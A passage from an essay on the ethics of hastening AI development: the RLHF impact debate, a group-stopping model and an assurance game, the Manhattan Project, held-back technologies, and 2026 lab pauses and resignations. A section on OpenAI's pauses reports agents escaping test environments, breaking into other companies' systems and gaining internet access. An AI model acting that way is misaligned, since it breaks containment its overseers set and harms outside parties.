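Paul Christiano relied on that claim when he defended his work. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. He had meant it as safety research, but OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment in AI.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argued that this research did more good than harm. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in how such training might fail. Once somebody had made the basic method work, others could study its failures and try to fix them. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF when it became commercially important, and that avoiding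 it would have created a different kind of overhang, in which the public underestimated AI for longer and then had a bigger shock.

Christiano thought that these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down. This is a weaker claim than OpenAI's, since some of the benefits would remain. He argued that the acceleration had done little harm, not that acceleration is good in itself.

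In a footnote he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought it might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The percentage and the number of days are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is just over four days. Measured in deaths, even four days is serious, because about 680,000 people die in that time.

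Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where the essay appeared, thought Christiano had badly underestimated the damage. He believed ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF accounted for most of its success. Christiano instead attributed that success to the free, convenient chat window and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

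After some argument, Christiano's and Habryka's estimates moved closer together. Christiano thought powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka thought the delay would have been eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building general AI, and because ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF accounts for only part of the delay, and Christiano's work accounts for only part of RLHF's share.

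Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether anything else would have worked as well as RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in early 2023, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially useless. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF didn't have some of its faults. One chatbot can't settle this, but Habryka had a point when he said that no capabilities lab unconnected with OpenAI had built its own version of RLHF by then.

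Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work must have made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. He was right, and his answer applies to harms as well as benefits, so it weakens the excuse that a breakthrough was inevitable.

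### Which week is lost

Christiano had another reason to think hastening AI did little harm. In 2018 few people were working to reduce its risks, so losing a week of their work didn't matter much. He expects most of the useful work to happen later, when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

Whether this is a good defence depends on which week the world loses. If safety research advances in step with AI, then bringing everything forward by a week in 2018 shortens only 2018, and every later stage lasts as long as it would have, as when Ord's curve slides to the left. But governments need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and universities need years to train researchers, however quickly models improve. For preparations like these, acceleration in 2018 removes the last week before dangerous systems arrive, which may be the most valuable week. Since testing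 can't start until a model exists, and elections won't be held early because a model is ready, the actual loss is probably a mixture of the two.

Bostrom also expects safety research to be moderately productive until powerful AI exists, very productive for some weeks or months afterwards, and then less productive again as researchers run out of easy problems. He therefore recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing powerful AI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

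The first half of this advice is dangerous if nobody follows the second half and pauses. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this doubt about OpenAI in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps drilling as usual while promising to do an amazing job on climate change at some point in the future. The comparison is harder to dismiss because OpenAI reportedly broke its promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety.

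The leading companies have since become more open to slowing down. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes a post in which OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, shortly after Anthropic had called for the option to pause. In the same post, OpenAI listed building an automated AI researcher and accelerating the economy among its main goals.

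If nobody would use the extra time for safety, delay loses most of its value, and hastening AI does correspondingly less harm. An employee of a careless lab might use this as a defence. But academics, governments and other companies also use the time to prepare, and she can't infer from her employer's carelessness that they will waste it.

Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no treaty and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He thinks the current lead, whoever holds it, is only a few months. An engineer who speeds up the leading lab may lengthen the pause that lab can take, while one who speeds up the second-place lab shortens it, even if both bring AI forward by the same number of minutes.

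## What happens when everyone gives the same excuse

The pause Bostrom favours ends when a competitor catches up, so it would last longer if the competitors paused too. Each of them can decline because the others would do the work anyway. This can be true of each lab even if nobody would do the work once they had all paused.

Suppose that five independent groups are looking for the same breakthrough, and each has a 3% chance of finding it in any month. Chances this small nearly add up, so the five together have a chance of about 15% a month. With n groups at work, the average wait in months is roughly

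1 / (0.03 × n)

For five groups, the wait is 6.7 months. It rises to 8.3 months if one group stops and to 33 months if four stop.

| Groups that have stopped | Average wait (months) | Delay added by the last group to stop (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | – |
| 1 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 5 | Endless | Unlimited |

Each group can truthfully say that the breakthrough would come only about seven weeks later without it. Those five delays add up to about eight months, but if all five groups stopped, the breakthrough would never come. The sum understates the effect of all five stopping because each group assumes that the other four will carry on, just as each of Parfit's two gunmen could assume that the other would fire.

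The table also shows that a group causes more delay by stopping when others have already stopped. The fourth group to stop adds ten times as much delay as the first. A lab that thinks its own restraint is pointless may be right today but badly wrong once two or three rivals have stopped.

Real labs are not independent, so losing one of the five groups could matter less or more than it does in the example. It hardly matters if all five are waiting for the same cheaper chip, but if they learn from each other's papers, it also slows the other four.

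### Each would stop if the others did

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but any lab that slows down alone risks losing. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on even if the other side stops. But many people at the labs say they would gladly slow down if everyone else did, which describes what game theorists call an assurance game.

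Some invented numbers show the difference. They give the value to one lab of each outcome when it has a single rival.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stops | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

A lab that races alone wins the market but also has to live with whatever it builds in a hurry. Here it values that outcome at 3, so it would rather stop along with its rival. If it valued racing alone at 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and it would race whatever the rival did. With the numbers in the table, if p is the chance that the rival stops, the lab does better by stopping when

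4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which is true when p is above two-thirds. So two labs that agree completely about the danger may both stop or both race, depending only on what each expects of the other.

More rivals make this harder. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each 90% likely to stop, and the pause fails if any one of them races. The chance that all four stop is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just under two-thirds. The lab therefore races, even though each rival was very probably willing to stop.

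There is some evidence that the labs are in an assurance game. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, and the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

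But signing a statement is easy and commits nobody to stop. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores complained that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

If a lab is certain its rivals will go ahead, it races, and its rivals then have good reason to expect it to go ahead too. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, this will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They trace the idea to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who predicted in the 1980s that machines would transform human life beyond recognition. In 1993 he added a new reason to expect this, that people would do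 whatever it took to get there first.

Fisher and Severini also examine how such beliefs turn into forecasts. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* rejected Vinge's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised, and in the more recent survey only 31% of those invited replied. People who thought AGI wasn't worth discussing were probably less likely to attend or to answer, so the results may partly reflect an older faith.

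Fisher and Severini analysed arguments and did not measure whether any forecast made a lab move faster. Progress since January 2025 has also weakened the case of the sceptics they describe, who doubted that AI would become so powerful. Still, a correct forecast can help bring about what it predicts.

Drago adds that people who believed their cause was inevitable would not need to recruit for it. Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to get it started, and Mechanize advertises for engineers. Drago's argument is not quite fair to Barnett and colleagues, who think people can change when the technology arrives. But the recruiting does suggest that engineers are scarce enough for their refusals to matter.

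### The German bomb

The people who started the atomic bomb project believed a rival was already working on a bomb. Historians now know what that rival was doing, so the case is a useful test of how far to trust such a belief.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Forge explains in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* that Szilard feared what Germany's excellent physicists might do for the Nazis, and that his fear grew after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938. In response, Szilard tried to keep further results out of German hands and urged the American government to start its own research.

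In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, since these would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because news of similar work had already reached the American press. The group published in March and April. Within days of the April paper, German physicists wrote to their government about the possible uses of uranium. Joliot-Curie's excuse was in effect that the information was coming out anyway, and his paper helped to start the German programme that Szilard feared.

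Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American journals let a committee of scientists hold back sensitive papers. Fermi's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor stayed secret. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result for graphite, probably because his samples contained impurities, and the Germans relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

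Forge's claim that Germany never had an atomic bomb programme goes too far. The German army took over uranium research in 1939 and considered a bomb. By 1942 it had concluded that one would take too long to affect the war, and the research continued on a small scale. German physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Allied investigators did not confirm how little Germany had done until late 1944, when they found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

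Szilard's fear was therefore reasonable in 1939 but out of date by 1942. In the years it took to learn of the German decision, the United States built an industry that employed over 100,000 people, mostly unaware that it had no serious competitor. The Manhattan Project also helped the Soviet Union become one, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets its plutonium bomb design. They tested a close copy in 1949.

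Almost nobody left the Manhattan Project when its original reason, the threat of a German bomb, disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, and he left Los Alamos that December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed out of curiosity, others because they hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

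Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the schedule, and the first test took place less than seven months later. He could hardly have persuaded anyone to follow him, because security officials had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Szilard stayed and tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 he and other scientists proposed in the Franck Report that the United States first demonstrate it on an uninhabited island, but the government ignored them.

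Forge suggests that scientists should do weapons research only during an immediate threat, and only as a group that keeps the rights to its designs and has the weapons destroyed afterwards. He admits this may be utopian. In a more modest version that seems practical, someone who joins a project because of a rival writes down at the start what evidence about the rival would make them leave, and then looks for it.

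AI labs know far more about their rivals than Szilard knew about his, because the rivals sell their models to the public, but they know much less about what those rivals would do during a pause. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in September 2026 that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He may be right, but he is predicting how China would respond to an offer to pause, and the best way to test that prediction is to make the offer.

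### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues could accept this history and still argue that nobody gives up a sufficiently valuable technology. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, collected examples against this view in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She thought many people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. One example is the vaccine against strep A, a common bacterium. American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about half a million people a year worldwide. She also notes that countries have mostly held back from genetically modifying people, with little coordination, even though it could make them more competitive.

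Barnett and colleagues reply that restraint works only if the technology has a substitute or its advantage comes slowly. In a passage Drago quotes, they say that when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", efforts to prevent it fail. Grace's examples and some related cases can be sorted by that rule.

| Technology | What people did | Substitute? | Quick, large advantage? |
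|---|---|---|---|
| Strep A vaccine | US regulators barred human trials for decades | Partly, since antibiotics treat the infection | No |
| Genetic modification of people | Most countries ban or avoid it | No | No, it would take a generation |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists postponed some experiments in 1974 | No | Not at once |
| Biological weapons | The US renounced them in 1969, and a treaty followed in 1972 | Yes, nuclear weapons | Doubtful |
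| Nuclear weapons | Most countries able to build them have not | No | Yes |

The vaccine, the modification of people and biological weapons all fit the rule well. Biological weapons also show that countries can break the treaties they sign. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning these weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

The pause on recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, most resembles what AI researchers now propose. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. Scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules in February 1975, research resumed, and a large industry grew out of it. But the pause lasted less than a year, few laboratories could do the work,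 and hardly any money was at stake.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the rule, although Barnett and colleagues use them as their main support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though many more could build them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. Treaties, inspections and the protection of nuclear-armed allies persuaded most governments not to acquire them. So countries can forgo even a technology that gives an overwhelming military advantage and has no substitute, if others guarantee their safety. But nuclear weapons offer no precedent for stopping the first country from building a new technology, which a pause at the frontier of AI would have to do.

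Another challenge to the rule comes from Drago, who argues that people can create substitutes. Wind and solar power were once too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and investors who worried about the climate paid to develop them anyway, and they now compete on cost. Drago hopes that AI tools that assist workers could become a substitute for full automation. But solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, whereas Barnett and colleagues expect an assistive tool to cost more than full automation because it still needs a worker. Wind and solar also took decades to become competitive. Drago himself warns that the market for assistive tools may shrink once machines have replaced enough of the people who would buy them.

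The rule has two gaps for AI. It covers only giving up a technology entirely, but someone who wants ten more years of safety research needs only a delay, which Barnett and colleagues concede is possible. It also assumes that whoever builds the technology gets the advantage. Grace points out that talk of an arms race makes little sense if the winner can't control what it has built. A government convinced of that danger would be playing the assurance game and have reason to stop if its rivals did. Bessent evidently isn't convinced, since he said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

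### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning and leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026) summarises his reasons in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon didn't call the labs' safety work fake, but he thought it was inadequate given the pressure they were under. He said researchers could see the hazards clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

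*AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports the view of Coxon, an insider, that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. If several labs each believe this about themselves, the worse-actor argument gives all of them a reason to hurry.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to make such a system reliably do what people want. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed. The two men seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about what one person should do about it.

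Two days before Coxon's announcement, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him hoping for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the labs established shared safety standards. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, three days earlier.

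On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its November sequel, he restates its plan in three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees.
2. Democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together.
3. The United States seeks agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

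Anthropic committed to the first step, giving outside evaluators access, without waiting for anyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access is permanent. This is a real concession, but it doesn't necessarily slow a lab down. The two steps that would affect the pace both depend on other people.

The sequel proposes laws, including a "speed limit" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Unlike most people who use the excuse, he also admits that a company at the front speeds up the whole field.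 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because the promise to stop depends on that belief, and Anthropic's head of alignment science says there is no plan yet.

At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an agreement may make each company a little safer, but it gives none of them much reason to expect the others to slow down.

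### What OpenAI's pauses tested

OpenAI did stop some of its work that year. In July it disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, five days later, revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

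The second pause stopped more kinds of work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November.

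Rivals don't seem to have stopped training in response. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some evaluations over the summer, but they did so because their own models had broken out of test environments, not as part of a bargain. Moonshot and Anthropic both released new models that autumn, but GPT-6.2 Astra still roughly equalled Anthropic's. So OpenAI lost some time and perhaps a few weeks in the lead because of the pauses and the abandoned release, but it stayed at the frontier.

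This is good evidence against the claim that a lab can't pause even briefly without falling too far behind to compete, but it is poor evidence about longer pauses. Eleven days is shorter than most of the gaps between leading labs' models, so a rival could hardly have used the time to get decisively ahead. OpenAI also paused to fix its own containment, and it never offered to extend the pause if other labs paused too. Nobody has yet tested whether a rival would accept such an offer.

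In the five-group example, if one group pauses for 11 days, the breakthrough comes about two days later on average. If all five pause together, it comes 11 days later. Short pauses by single labs therefore slow overall progress only a little. They are useful mainly because the lab can make repairs during the pause, and because they are evidence that stopping is possible.

### Quitting, organising and supporting rules

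One employee who quits has little direct effect on the pace of AI, because most researchers are easy to replace. Quitting could have a much larger effect on other people if they know about it. Rotblat left in silence, and nobody followed him. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. That made it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for how powerful Anthropic's models were.

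It is hard to say how much Coxon's resignation changed. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement and Pachocki's essay came before it, and Amodei's essay appeared only four days after. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him while remaining at the company. A later resignation may attract much less attention than his did.

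Staying and organising suits the assurance game better, because there the difficulty is that nobody knows what the others will do. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signers on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Signers can see from such a list how many colleagues share their worry, though they learn less from anonymous signatures. Employees could go further with a conditional promise, such as a pledge by pretraining researchers to stop work on larger models once 80% of their counterparts at every leading lab had made the same pledge. Signers would give up little until enough people had joined for the promise to work. It would also show who meant it when they said they would stop if others did.

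A conditional pledge would still leave out any lab whose staff refused to sign, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Rules that bind every lab avoid both problems, at least within one country. Sanders's proposed pause and Amodei's speed limit are very different, but under either one a lab wouldn't have to guess what its domestic rivals will do. So people who say they would stop if the others did have a strong reason to support some such rule. If they oppose all of them, other labs' behaviour probably isn't their real reason for carrying on.

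The best remaining objection is that foreign rivals could keep going. Calcalist reports that Coxon thinks stopping a worldwide race might at some point require drastic steps, such as temporarily banning developers from making their models more capable. A ban in the United States alone would not bind Chinese labs, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a treaty isn't enough without inspections. But Chinese open-weight models trail the best American models by several months and partly learn from them, so the United States might keep its lead through a short pause. A long pause would need China's agreement and a way to check that both countries were keeping to it.

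An employee who wants more time for safety can compare leaving her lab with campaigning for a rule that delays AI. In the earlier example of a lab with 500 researchers, the average one brought AI forward by about 53 minutes. If her campaigning, testimony or votes added a one in ten thousand chance of a rule that delayed AI by a year, the expected delay would also be about 53 minutes. Nobody can measure such a small chance, and a clumsy campaign could make the rule less likely. But an experienced researcher whom legislators will listen to might well do better than one in ten thousand, and she could campaign both before and after leaving.
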